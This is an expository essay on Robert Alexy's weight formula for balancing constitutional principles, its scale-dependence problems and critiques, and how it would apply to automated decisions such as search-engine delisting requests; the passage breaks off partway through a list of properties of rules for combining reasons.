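# Formal weighting of incommensurable and culturally variable values in automated decisions

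## What it means for a machine to weigh values

Formal weighting of values is the attempt to settle a conflict between values, such as privacy and freedom of information, by an explicit, usually numerical procedure. Judges, officials and ordinary people regularly resolve such conflicts by saying that one consideration outweighs another, mostly without explaining the metaphor further. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy offers a weight formula that compares two competing principles as a quotient, and researchers have built programs on the same idea. A programmer who automates the decision also needs more than the metaphor, because a computer can't execute it. The subject therefore draws on constitutional law, the philosophy of value and, to a lesser extent, measurement theory.

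### The delisting case

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to ask search engines to delist certain results about them, which means removing those results from searches for their name. According to the summary in Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the search engine must comply if the links are inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive.

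Suppose someone asks a search engine to stop listing a newspaper report in searches for their name. The report is ten years old and accurately describes the requester's conviction for a minor offence. It will stay on the newspaper's own site either way. Privacy counts for removing the link, the public's access to information counts against it, and a program has to answer yes or no.

Google receives many requests of this general kind. *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* reports that between May 2014 and May 2019, about 502,000 requesters asked Google to delist some 3.2 million web addresses. That is roughly 1,750 addresses a day. The paper also reports that Google found 45% of the addresses met the criteria for delisting. *Five Years of the Right to Be Forgotten*, a study by Google researchers, found that 17% of removals concerned a requester's legal history,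 including crimes.

Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* describes an automated triage that identifies straightforward requests, which software can settle. Specially trained reviewers handle the rest and can refer hard cases to senior staff and attorneys. The program in the example is simpler because it has no reviewer. The difference is perhaps smaller than it looks, since classifying a request as straightforward will often involve judging which considerations could outweigh others.

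### Rules, principles and the proportionality test

The easiest way to program the case would be to write a rule, such as "Delist every report of a minor conviction after seven years." In Alexy's account, rules are definitive commands. If a rule's conditions hold, people must do exactly what it requires, and they either comply or they don't. A program could apply the delisting rule by subtracting one date from another, without weighing anything. Lawyers call applying a rule this way subsumption, which means bringing the facts under the rule's conditions.

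Privacy and public access to information are principles, norms that require people to realise something as far as the facts and competing norms allow. Alexy calls them "optimization requirements". Taken alone, privacy requires the search engine to delist the report, and public access requires it to keep the report. Each requirement holds only prima facie, until one has considered the other. Principles are applied by balancing, which determines how far each has to give way, just as rules are applied by subsumption.

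Alexy took the distinction between rules and principles from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and changed it. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* locates the change in the idea that a solution to a conflict should maximise the joint reach of the two principles. The same article disputes that his theory accurately represents the test that German courts apply. *Giovanni Battista Ratti's Critique of Principles Theory* discusses a more radical opponent, who thinks rules and principles cannot be told apart at all. These are mostly disputes about whether the theory describes the law correctly. The designer of a decision program can use the distinction without taking a position on them, because it marks a practical choice between writing the answer into the conditions beforehand and leaving it open until the program has compared both sides.

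Courts balance only at the last step of the proportionality test. Prussian administrative judges developed an early version of the test in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to statutes that limit constitutional rights. A measure that restricts a right must have a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and not be excessive. Some authors count three steps because they treat the legitimate aim as part of suitability, but the requirements are the same either way, as *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* (2019) points out.

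The legitimate aim seldom causes trouble. Protecting a requester's privacy qualifies, and doing a favour to a large advertiser would not.

Suitability rules out measures that harm one principle without advancing their aim. Alexy's example is a German law that required everyone applying for a hunting licence to pass a shooting examination, including people who wanted to hunt only with falcons. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the requirement for falconers because it could not see how a shooting test promotes the proper practice of falconry. Such cases are rare because most laws promote their aims at least a little, which is enough to make them suitable. Delisting would be unsuitable if the old report never came up in searches for the requester's name.

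In practice, the necessity test rules out more measures. Of two measures that serve the aim about equally well, the state must choose the one that interferes less with the competing principle. Germany once banned puffed-rice sweets, chiefly Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, so that shoppers would not mistake them for chocolate. The court struck down the ban because labelling the sweets would protect shoppers just as well. Similarly, the search engine could drop the report from its index entirely or hide it only from searches for the requester's name. If the worry is about employers and neighbours who look the requester up, hiding the report from name searches helps about as much and still lets people researching, say, local crime find it.

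Neither step so far requires weights. Both look for what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes one side better off and the other no worse off. Finding one requires checking only whether each principle is served better, worse or equally well, so nobody has to decide how much a falconer's freedom is worth in units of orderly hunting. Alexy adds the condition that the choice between the two measures must not affect any other principle or goal. If labels on sweets had required many expensive inspectors, public money would have entered the comparison, and labels would no longer have been a clear Pareto improvement.

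The last step is also slightly less separate from the earlier ones than this suggests. The court had to accept that a label protects shoppers as well as a ban does. If some shoppers never read labels, the ban protects them slightly better, and someone has to ask whether that advantage is worth the loss of freedom, which is a question for the last step.

Balancing begins once no avoidable losses remain. After the search engine has settled on the mildest effective form of delisting, any further gain for the requester's privacy is a loss for people who want to know about the conviction. The decision-maker must then compare the loss to one principle with the gain to the other. The worse the setback to one, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Assessing each principle separately no longer helps, so the decision-maker needs weights of some sort, whether or not anybody writes them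 down as numbers.

### Units, comparisons and scales

Philosophers have three terms for the ways such a comparison can be difficult, and the terms are easy to confuse. An example from Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* helps to distinguish them. Someone can either spend an annual bonus on a new car or donate it to Oxfam.

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both, as there is probably no unit that measures both the usefulness of a car and the fulfilment of a moral duty. Two options are incomparable if no comparison holds between them in the respect that matters for the choice, so that it is false that the car is better than the donation, or worse, or equal to it, or on a par with it. Two options are on a par, in Chang's use of the phrase, if they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal, which is how a thoughtful person might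 see the car and the donation after taking everything into account. (Whether there are such cases is contested, and much of the debate turns on the small-improvement argument, which asks what happens when one of the options gets slightly better.)

Chang argues, with convincing examples, that options can be comparable even when the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that they share no unit. Giving the money to Oxfam may well be better than buying the car with respect to moral goodness. Justice and mercy have no common unit either, yet a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than one traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. If no comparison holds between two options, however, they can't share a unit, because a shared unit would supply a comparison. So the lack of a common unit for privacy and public access does not show that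 removing the old report cannot be compared with keeping it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* warns that authors use these words differently. It calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which would include options on a par. Chang's usage has the advantage of distinguishing the lack of a common unit from the lack of a verdict, which matters because a program can perhaps work without a common unit but has to return a verdict.

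In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the operations they permit. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but neither the gaps nor the ratios between those numbers correspond to anything in the minerals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. On an interval scale, equal differences are also meaningful, so one can subtract and average values. Celsius is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, which do not differ by a factor of two, although equal differences in Celsius remain equal in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as kilograms, metres or kelvins, has a true zero, and only on a ratio scale can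 one divide values and say that one is twice another.

Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal ratings, which strictly speaking broke the rules, and he granted that this often led to fruitful results. But he warned that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The warning matters for legal balancing, where judges often grade an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious. These grades have an order, but anyone who multiplies and divides them in a formula also needs to know whether the distances and ratios between them are meaningful.

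### What changes when a program decides

A judge balances two principles for the parties to one case and gives reasons, whereas a program needs a source for its weights. The developers can fix them in advance, for instance by deciding how much each year since the conviction reduces the importance of public access. They can have the program learn weights from data, such as human reviewers' decisions on earlier requests. Or they can have a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, produce a judgment for each request, in which case the weights may never appear as numbers.

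Many laws are written in a way that makes it hard to fix weights in advance. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, observe that many legal rules leave room for a judge to interpret them afterwards and in context, and that such rules are hard to turn into general standards beforehand. Learned weights are hard to read as values. In a neural network, a "weight" is a setting on the link between two nodes, and Tasioulas notes in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that the nodes do not correspond to the rules and principles a competent lawyer would consider. Nothing guarantees that any of these settings represents the importance of a value such as privacy. A language model asked for a judgment on the spot can give reasons, but a reader can't assume that those reasons produced the answer.

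Consistency is still a good reason to give such decisions to a program. Tasioulas describes a study of the American asylum system in which applications were assigned to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats figures like these as an argument for algorithms, because the same code gives the same result in identical cases. He concedes that consistent results can still be wrong. His argument also applies better to fixed and learned weights than to language models, which usually choose their words with some randomness and so may give different answers to the same request.

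Consistency has a drawback when the law permits more than one outcome. Tasioulas points out that vague or incommensurable legal considerations can leave a range of lawful outcomes. Two judges may then differ without either making a mistake. A judge chooses within that range for one case, but a program with fixed weights chooses in the same way for every requester, so setting the weights is close to legislating.

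Automated systems also spread errors widely. A human decision-maker reaches a limited number of people, whereas an automated system applies one set of decision rules to everyone it affects. Orwat and colleagues warn that even small biases in the data or the algorithm can therefore affect large parts of a population. At the volume Google handled in its first five years of delisting requests, a weight that caused the wrong decision on one address in a hundred would have produced 32,000 wrong decisions. Few of the people affected would be able to notice. Orwat and colleagues add that outsiders often can't see which criteria a system used or how it weighted them, which makes a bad outcome hard to prove or contest. In the delisting case, the requester at least receives an answer, but a member of the public who searches for the name can't tell which report is missing.

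Critics of formal weighting raise three objections that apply however the program gets its weights. First, they argue that some values share no common scale, so a formula cannot validly combine numbers for privacy and public access. Second, people in different cultures weight the same values differently, so a program that serves many countries has to impose some people's weights on everyone else. Third, the factors that can count for or against a decision are endless, so any list a programmer writes will omit something that matters in some case.

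## The weight formula of constitutional law

Alexy developed his weight formula in reply to critics who doubted that balancing could be rational. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that no rational standards exist for it, so weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively", according to custom. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thought that balancing ends in "subjective and decisionistic evaluations", meaning that somebody simply decides. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) quotes both and concedes that they would be right if balancing had no structure.

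Alexy wanted to structure balancing the way lawyers structure the application of rules, but with arithmetic in place of logic. Suppose a man kills a sleeping person who had taken no precautions. A judge can reason that the killer knowingly exploited the victim's defencelessness, that whoever does so kills treacherously, that a treacherous killing is murder, and that the punishment for murder is life imprisonment. Logic can't prove any of these premises, and a defence lawyer may dispute each of them. But setting the argument out like this makes it clear which premises the judge needs and how they lead to the sentence.

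### The Law of Balancing

Under Alexy's Law of Balancing, the worse the setback to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. To apply the law, a judge must grade the setback and the importance of satisfying the competing principle, then decide whether that importance justifies the setback.

Alexy treats both setback and importance as harms, so that the formula doesn't have to divide a harm by a benefit. He measures importance by asking what would happen without the interference. The importance of protecting someone's reputation by awarding damages, for example, is the harm their reputation would suffer if the court awarded nothing. The judge therefore compares the loss that the decision causes with the loss that it prevents, and can call both "intensity of interference".

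Alexy grades intensities as light, moderate or serious, and defends the grades by showing how they operate in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One of these decisions, *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997), concerned a regulation that required cigarette packets to carry warnings such as "Smoking causes cancer". Five tobacco companies complained that, among other things, the state was forcing them to spread an opinion they considered untenable.

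Before balancing anything, the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany had to decide which right was at stake. The packets attributed the warnings to the health ministers of the European Community, and in a survey the companies submitted, about 90% of smokers thought the manufacturers had nothing to do with the content. The court concluded that the regulation affected the companies' freedom to pursue their profession, but not their freedom of expression. Had buyers taken the warnings for the companies' own opinion, the court would have had to weigh freedom of expression. A program cannot apply the formula until this question of subsumption is answered.

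On Alexy's reading, the court treated the duty to print warnings as a light interference with professional freedom. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference, and other measures would fall in between. The health risks of smoking are great, so the reasons for the warnings are serious. Because the interference was light and the reasons serious, the court could call the outcome "obvious". The court's own test is whether the burden stays within what people can reasonably be expected to bear, in an overall weighing of the severity of the interference against the reasons for it. The court did not include grades such as "light" and "serious" in its statement of that test.

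The tobacco example is easy to grade because it involves money and disease statistics. Alexy uses a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic* to show that judges can also grade less tangible losses. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 Deutschmarks, and the magazine took the case to the Constitutional Court.

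The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with freedom of expression because they might make the magazine's staff less willing to keep working as before. The magazine had invented surnames at birth for several people in the same piece, including "born Citizen" for the federal president, Richard von Weizsäcker. In that context, the court considered "born Murderer" at most a moderate interference with the officer's personality right, and perhaps only a light one. It graded "cripple" as serious because publicly calling a severely disabled person this humiliates them and shows a lack of respect. The magazine therefore won on "born Murderer" but lost on "cripple".

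Against Habermas and Schlink, Alexy claims only that rational grading is possible in at least some cases, and he allows that one can argue about whether "born Murderer" was really so mild. He also admits that the grades depend on assumptions about what threatens free speech and what it means to have dignity, which the Law of Balancing does not supply. He replies that courts give reasons for these assumptions, and that people who argue in public are reflecting, so they are neither arbitrary nor merely following custom, even where they also follow precedent. That seems a fair answer to Habermas's charge of unreflective weighing. It is less effective against Schlink, because two judges may both give decent reasons and still grade the same insult differently.

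### From grades to a quotient

Alexy assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 4 to light, moderate and serious. If $i$ stands for the principle that a decision interferes with and $j$ for its competitor, the simplest version of the weight formula is

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i}{I_j}$$

$I_i$ is the intensity of the interference with the first principle. $I_j$ is the intensity of the interference that the competitor would suffer if the decision-maker refrained. The result, $W_{i,j}$, is the concrete weight of the first principle, which is always relative to this rival in this case. Above 1, principle $i$ takes precedence, and below 1, principle $j$ does. Three grades on each side give nine combinations:

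| | $I_j$ light (1) | $I_j$ moderate (2) | $I_j$ serious (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I_i$ light (1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $I_i$ moderate (2) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $I_i$ serious (4) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The quotient for the tobacco case is 1/4, so the warnings are constitutional. For "born Murderer", it is 4/2 = 2, or 4 if the insult was light, and freedom of expression takes precedence either way. For "cripple", it is 4/4 = 1.

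### Stalemates and discretion

In six of the nine combinations, one principle outweighs the other. The other three are stalemates, in which the constitution permits both the measure and its omission. Alexy later described the "cripple" half of the *Titanic* case as a typical stalemate. The Constitutional Court found "no flaw in the balancing" by the Düsseldorf judges, so their award of damages stood. With the same grades, a refusal to award damages would presumably have stood too.

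The formula leaves a third of the combinations open, and constitutional lawyers use these stalemates as part of their reply to an objection that the jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde raised in the 1990s. He argued that judges who test every statute for proportionality take over the work of parliament. In a stalemate, the choice stays with whoever made the original decision. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* gives the example of a parliament that limits nitrogen oxide emissions from certain brown-coal power plants to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If the limit burdens business about as much as the remaining emissions burden the environment, and both principles have the same general importance, the quotient is 1, and a court has no grounds to demand a stricter or looser limit.

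The arithmetic does not determine who should win a tie, however. Under the usual definition, a measure fails only if the interference outweighs the aim, so the government wins ties. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* notes that this is a substantive choice. The definition could equally require the aim to outweigh the interference, in which case the citizen would win them.

The six combinations that do have a winner are also disputed. *Una vez más*, an article on a rival "positivist" weight formula, objects that the laws of balancing only limit what a decision-maker may do, while Alexy's formula turns them into norms about which principle to prefer. In the tobacco case, the two readings differ on whether a quotient of 1/4 means that the state may require warnings or that it must. The court only had to decide that it may. A programmer who writes "if the quotient is below 1, interfere"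 has adopted the stronger reading, perhaps without noticing.

### Nine grades and the dropped cigar stub

Three grades are crude, so where a finer division makes sense, Alexy applies the same three-part scale within each grade. A serious interference can then be less serious, moderately serious or very serious, and the light and moderate grades split in the same way. This makes nine grades, from very light to very serious. He stops there because a third round would produce descriptions like "seriously slightly moderate", which nobody understands. A judge has to justify each grade, and can't do so if its meaning is unclear.

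The nine grades take the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, a geometric sequence, and the formula divides one side's value by the other's. An alternative is to number the grades from 1 to 9 and subtract one side from the other. With three grades, Alexy considers the two methods equally good, since subtraction gives 0 for every stalemate and a positive or negative number for every other combination. He thinks the difference shows in extreme cases, such as a state imprisoning someone for life for dropping a cigar stub in the street. The interference with freedom is very serious and the reason for it is as trivial as possible. Subtraction gives 9 − 1 = 8, whereas the quotient is 256/1 = 256.

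Alexy prefers 256 because he believes a right gains force disproportionately as the interference gets worse. He also uses this to answer critics who say that balancing weakens constitutional rights. If the last few steps of an interference add far more weight than the first few, ordinary public interests will rarely justify the worst interferences. The example is a little less impressive than it looks, though, because 256 is 2 to the power of 8, and when the formula contains only two intensities, the quotient and the difference always favor the same side. The choice of values can affect the verdict only when the formula has more terms.

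### Abstract weight

So far the formula treats all principles as equally important. Alexy thinks that many constitutional principles are, but the right to life, for instance, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. He therefore multiplies each intensity by the abstract weight of its principle:

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i}{I_j \cdot W_j}$$

($W$ with one subscript is an abstract weight, and $W$ with two subscripts is the concrete weight that the formula produces.) Equal abstract weights cancel, but unequal ones can reverse the result. Suppose a strict quarantine seriously restricts people's freedom in order to avert a moderate threat to life. If only the intensities count, the quotient is 4/2 = 2 and the quarantine is not justified. If life has an abstract weight of 4 and freedom has one of 1, the quotient becomes (4 · 1)/(2 · 4) = 1/2 and the quarantine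 is justified.

Using the values 1, 2 and 4 again for abstract weight assumes, as Alexy states openly, that abstract weight affects the result as much as intensity does. García-Yzaguirre argues in *Abstract Weight Revisited* that abstract weight expresses a defeasible priority between principles, one that the circumstances of a case can override. A priority of 2 to 1 works like this in the formula. But with a priority of 4 to 1, even a serious restriction of freedom against a light threat to life gives only a tie, (4 · 1)/(1 · 4) = 1. Freedom could therefore never win unless the evidence for the threat was also weaker, a consequence that Alexy doesn't discuss.

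### Reliability and the cannabis judgment

Evidence is the last thing the formula has to take into account. By what Alexy calls the Epistemic Law of Balancing, a heavier interference with a right requires more certain premises. He takes the grades from the Federal Constitutional Court, which distinguishes three levels of strictness in reviewing a legislature's assumptions. Premises that are certain or reliable get the value 1, plausible ones get 1/2, and premises that are merely not evidently false get 1/4. With these values as $R_i$ and $R_j$, the complete weight formula is

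$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

Doubt reduces the weight of whichever side it affects. A serious harm for which the evidence is merely not evidently false counts as 4 · 1/4 = 1, the same as a light harm that is certain to happen. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* accepts such discounting when a court balances individual rights against collective goods, but points out that other areas of law may need a threshold instead. Criminal law is an example, since a court does not halve the sentence when it finds a defendant's guilt merely plausible.

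The reliability values originally applied only to factual premises, such as how dangerous a drug is. According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Alexy at first hesitated to extend them to normative premises but later agreed that they could be. On this wider view, a judge who is unsure whether an insult is serious can express that doubt in $R$ instead of lowering the grade.

Courts rarely state all six values. Alexy shows how to infer a missing one with the Constitutional Court's judgment on the criminal prohibition of cannabis. The court upheld the prohibition, so the quotient can't have been above 1. It was certain that the prohibition interfered with people's liberty, so $R_i$ is 1. The court called the legislature's assumptions about the dangers of the drug uncertain but "maintainable", which makes $R_j$ 1/2. Alexy treats the abstract weights of liberty and public health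 as equal, so they cancel. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the bottom of the fraction comes to no more than 4 · 1/2 = 2. The top, which is now just the intensity of the interference with liberty, can't be more than 2 either. Hence the court must have regarded the prohibition as a moderate interference at most:

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1}{4 \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = 1$$

I think this is the formula's most useful application, because it reveals a commitment that the court did not spell out. But the inference depends on every other value being right. The arithmetic shows only that certain statements can't all be true together, not which one to give up. Someone who thinks a criminal ban is obviously a serious interference could conclude instead that the court should have struck the ban down, since 4/2 = 2. Or they could question the assumption about abstract weights. If public health has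 twice the abstract weight of this liberty, the denominator doubles to 4, and a serious interference is compatible with the judgment.

The three cases also give only limited support to Alexy's account of German law. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his theory is particularly unsuitable for decisions in which the court finds a statute unconstitutional, and none of the three cases is such a decision. The court upheld the tobacco regulation and the cannabis ban, and in the *Titanic* case it partly overturned an award of damages. The court did strike down the rules on falconers and puffed-rice sweets, but at the earlier steps of the test, which don't require a weight formula.

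### More than two principles

Many conflicts involve more than two principles. For these there is an extended formula, which calculates the product of intensity, abstract weight and reliability for each principle separately and adds up the products on each side. With two principles on each side, it looks like this:

$$W_{i+k,\,j+l} = \frac{I_i W_i R_i + I_k W_k R_k}{I_j W_j R_j + I_l W_l R_l}$$

One side can also have several principles and the other only one. If all the other values are 1, two moderate losses add up to 2 + 2 = 4, the same as one serious loss.

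Simple addition is correct only if the principles on the same side don't overlap, a condition that *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* quotes from Alexy's work. If a measure restricts a newspaper, a lawyer could list freedom of the press, freedom of expression and the public's right to information. These largely describe the same loss, so adding them would count it up to three times. The formula has no term for overlap, so whoever lists the principles has to deal with it beforehand.

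### What the numbers stand for

Alexy says the numbers in the formula only illustrate the structure of balancing. Only numbers can be divided, and judges don't have any, so what they do is merely analogous to division. The real premises are judgments about how bad an interference is, how important a principle is and how reliable the evidence is.

Alexy also rules out measuring intensities on a continuous scale, such as one from 0 to 1. Lawyers often find it hard to tell light from moderate, and in some cases they can barely tell light from serious. In his earlier book *A Theory of Constitutional Rights*, he considered only continuous scales and concluded, as he still does, that legal reasoning cannot use them. The formula became possible when he considered that a scale can be discrete, with no points between its values, and that balancing can begin with as few as two grades.

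Alexy answers the objection that legal reasoning is not calculation by arguing that each number represents a proposition, such as "The interference with the freedom of expression is serious". Someone has to justify that proposition by argument, often moral argument. The half of the *Titanic* case that concerns the word "cripple", for example, depends on the judgment that the word humiliates a disabled person. He regards the formula as a way of organising such arguments, not a substitute for them. He responds separately to the objection that the two sides have no common measure, by appealing to the shared point of view of the constitution.

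A program has to use the illustrative numbers literally. It can't divide "serious" by "moderate", so a developer or another piece of software must supply a 4 and a 2, and the serious loss then counts for exactly twice as much as the moderate one. Alexy gives no argument that it is exactly twice as bad, and for his purposes he doesn't need one. A judge who gets an absurd quotient can reconsider the grades, but a program can do this only if its developers also store the reasons for the numbers and build in a way to reconsider them. For the simplest version of the formula, developers could avoid the problem by storing the nine verdicts in a table, but in the versions with products and sums, the choice of numbers affects the verdicts.

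### The delisting request in numbers

Granting the request to delist the ten-year-old report of a minor conviction would interfere with the public's access to information, so access is principle $i$ and the requester's privacy is principle $j$. The loss of access seems light, since the offence was minor and people can still find the report in other ways, so $I_i$ is 1. If the link stays, anyone who looks the requester up will learn about the conviction, which is plausibly a moderate interference with privacy, so $I_j$ is 2. If the two principles have equal abstract weight, the quotient is 1/2, and the program delists the report.

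Reliability changes this. Delisting is certain to remove the report from searches for the name, so $R_i$ is 1. That employers or neighbours will actually search for the name and hold the conviction against the requester is plausible but not certain, so $R_j$ is 1/2. Now the result is

$$W_{i,j} = \frac{1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1}{2 \cdot 1 \cdot \frac{1}{2}} = 1$$

A constitutional court could respond to this stalemate by leaving the earlier decision in place. The search engine's program makes the first decision, so its developers need an additional rule for ties.

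Adding a second principle can change the result even when it mostly repeats a harm already counted under the first. People with old convictions have an interest in a fresh start, which one could enter beside privacy. If keeping the link interferes with this interest lightly and the evidence is again plausible, it adds 1 · 1 · 1/2 = 1/2 to the denominator. The quotient drops from 1 to 1/1.5, or 2/3, and the program now delists the report. But a fresh start is difficult mainly because employers and neighbours find out about the conviction, and the program has already counted that under privacy.

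## What happens when grades become numbers

Alexy's values of 1, 2 and 4 for light, moderate and serious are one choice among many. If two competing principles are otherwise equal, the choice makes no difference, because a serious interference outweighs a moderate one whether the scale is 1, 2, 4 or 1, 2, 3 or 1, 50, 51.

That changes when the formula adds or multiplies.

### The same grades with different winners

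Suppose a measure would seriously interfere with one principle, and not taking it would moderately interfere with two others. The three principles have equal abstract weight, and the evidence for each interference is certain. The extended formula then compares the serious interference with the sum of the two moderate ones.

In a second case, only two principles compete, but their abstract weights differ. The measure would seriously interfere with a principle of light abstract weight, and refraining would moderately interfere with a principle of moderate abstract weight. The formula multiplies interference by abstract weight, so it compares serious times light with moderate times moderate.

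| Values for light, moderate, serious | Serious against moderate + moderate | Serious × light against moderate × moderate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 against 4, loses | 3 against 4, loses |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 against 4, tie | 4 against 4, tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 against 4, wins | 5 against 4, wins |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 against 6, wins | 9 against 9, tie |

The facts and the grades are the same in every row, so the verdict changes only because the numbers assigned to the grades change.

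The last row shows that addition and multiplication depend on different things. The product case is a tie whenever the ratio of serious to moderate equals the ratio of moderate to light, so 1, 3, 9 and 1, 10, 100 give the same result as 1, 2, 4. To multiply, then, one has to know that the two ratios are equal. To add, one also has to know how large they are, because the first case depends on whether a serious interference is more or less than twice as bad as a moderate one. Alexy's reason for preferring a geometric sequence, that a right gains force disproportionately as the interference gets worse, counts against 1, 2, 3. But it doesn't favor 1, 2, 4 over 1, 3, 9, and those two sequences give different results in the first case.

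In Stevens's terms, light, moderate and serious are ordinal grades. They have an order, but the arithmetic also depends on the ratios between the numbers assigned to them, and the grades don't determine which ratios are correct. Changing only the unit is harmless, since 10, 20 and 40 give the same verdicts as 1, 2 and 4.

### How often the order is enough

If each side has one of three grades for intensity and one of three for abstract weight, there are 81 ways to pair the two sides. The order of the grades settles 63 of them, because the two sides are identical or one is at least as high on both measures. In the other 18, one side has the greater intensity and the other has the greater abstract weight, so the winner depends on the numbers assigned to the grades.

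Alexy uses the same three values for intensity and abstract weight, so only four of the 81 pairings depend on which values are chosen. In all four, one side has a serious and a light grade and the other has two moderate grades. But this assumes that a step in abstract weight counts for as much as a step in intensity. The problem grows when reliability is added as a third factor. If each factor has its own scale, the order of the grades alone leaves 324 of the 729 pairings undecided, or 44%.

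One of Alexy's results depends on the scale in this way. He inferred from the cannabis judgment that the Federal Constitutional Court must have regarded the prohibition as a moderate interference at most, because a serious danger with merely plausible evidence counts as 4 · 1/2 = 2. On a scale of 1, 2, 3, the same danger counts as 3 · 1/2 = 1.5. A moderate interference, at 2, would then outweigh the danger, so the court must have regarded a criminal ban as a light interference with liberty. It seems odd for a conclusion about what the judges thought to depend on numbers they never used.

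The delisting program has a similar weakness. It reached a tie because a moderate loss of privacy with plausible evidence scores 2 · 1/2 = 1, the same as a light and certain loss of public access. If a developer changes the intensities to 1, 3 and 9 but forgets to adjust the reliability values, the privacy side rises to 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 and the program removes the report.

### Lines, stones, apples and oranges

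The legal scholar Niels Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013) includes scale dependence in a broader criticism of the formula. The title alludes to the American judge Antonin Scalia's comparison of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Petersen argues that the formula's arithmetic requires a ratio scale, and so a common unit for the competing values. Even the German scholars who tried to establish a hierarchy of constitutional values sought only to rank them. With only a ranking, an arbitrary choice of scale can decide the case, so he concludes that the formula's structure can't justify balancing.

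Petersen slightly overstates what the two-principle formula requires. Squaring every value turns the intensities and abstract weights into 1, 4 and 16, and the reliabilities into 1, 1/4 and 1/16. The quotients change, but none crosses 1, so every verdict stays the same. Equal steps between grades are therefore enough as long as the formula only multiplies. The extended formula also adds, so it does need a ratio scale. The grades themselves provide neither equal steps nor a ratio scale.

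Martin Borowski replied in the same journal issue, in *On Apples and Oranges. Comment on Niels Petersen*, that an ordinal scale is enough to decide a case, because the judge only has to know whether one side outweighs the other, not by how much. He concedes that if balancing did require a cardinal scale, which expresses weight in numbers, even a single balancing judgment would be almost impossible to justify. But he considers Alexy's three grades far removed from a continuous measurement. He says it is debatable whether they form a kind of cardinal scale, though they are nearly as easy to justify as an ordinal one and permit the formula's calculations.

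Borowski is right that the verdict only requires an order between the two totals, but that order doesn't follow from the order of the grades that make them up, as both cases in the table show. He also seems to confuse how many values a scale has with what its numbers mean. The Mohs scale is ordinal even though it has only ten main steps, while the number of eggs in a box is just as discrete and can be meaningfully divided. A judge can give good reasons for calling an interference serious without giving any reason to call it twice as bad as a moderate one. Borowski asserts that three grades permit the arithmetic, but he doesn't explain where the ratios come from.

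His other defence, that Alexy's numbers are only illustrations, is better. If a judge has already reached a result by argument and chooses numbers to match it, it doesn't matter that other numbers would have given a different result. This defence doesn't apply to a program, because a program has no earlier result to match.

Petersen also examines two attempts to compare values without a common unit. In one, Christoph Engel divides the gain for one value by the greatest possible gain and the loss to the other by the greatest possible loss, then compares the two percentages. A measure would pass if it achieved 20% of the possible gain for one value and caused 10% of the possible loss to the other. Petersen objects that this implicitly gives both values the same total weight. It also requires someone to judge whether a measure restricts, for instance, freedom of religion by 30%, 40% or 50%,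 which he thinks is impossible.

Paul-Erik Veel borrows from the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. For each option, he measures how far each value stands above a minimum level of protection and multiplies the results. Suppose that if the search engine removes a link, privacy stands 6 points above its minimum and public access 2. If the link stays, privacy stands 3 points above and access 5. The products are 12 for removing the link and 15 for keeping it, so the link stays. Measuring access in units a tenth of the size changes the products to 120 and 150 but not the winner, so privacy and access don't need a common unit. But if keeping the link left privacy at 2 points instead of 3, the product for keeping it would be 10 and the link would be removed, even though the two options rank the same on privacy as before. The method therefore still needs meaningful distances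 within each value, not just a ranking.

### Six rules for combining reasons

The worked cases raise the question of how reasons should add up. In *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing*, Knoks, Shao and colleagues compare six rules by their formal properties. In their framework, each reason counts for or against an action and has a positive weight. Each rule uses the reasons to classify the action as obligatory, forbidden or optional.

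Four of the properties they examine separate the rules from one another:

- Polarity monotony means that if an action is obligatory, a further reason for it leaves it obligatory, and likewise for forbidden actions.
- Commensurate removal means that taking away two equally weighty reasons from opposite sides changes nothing.
- Sensitivity means that any additional reason breaks a tie.
- Union monotony means that if two sets of reasons give the same answer, the combined set gives it too.

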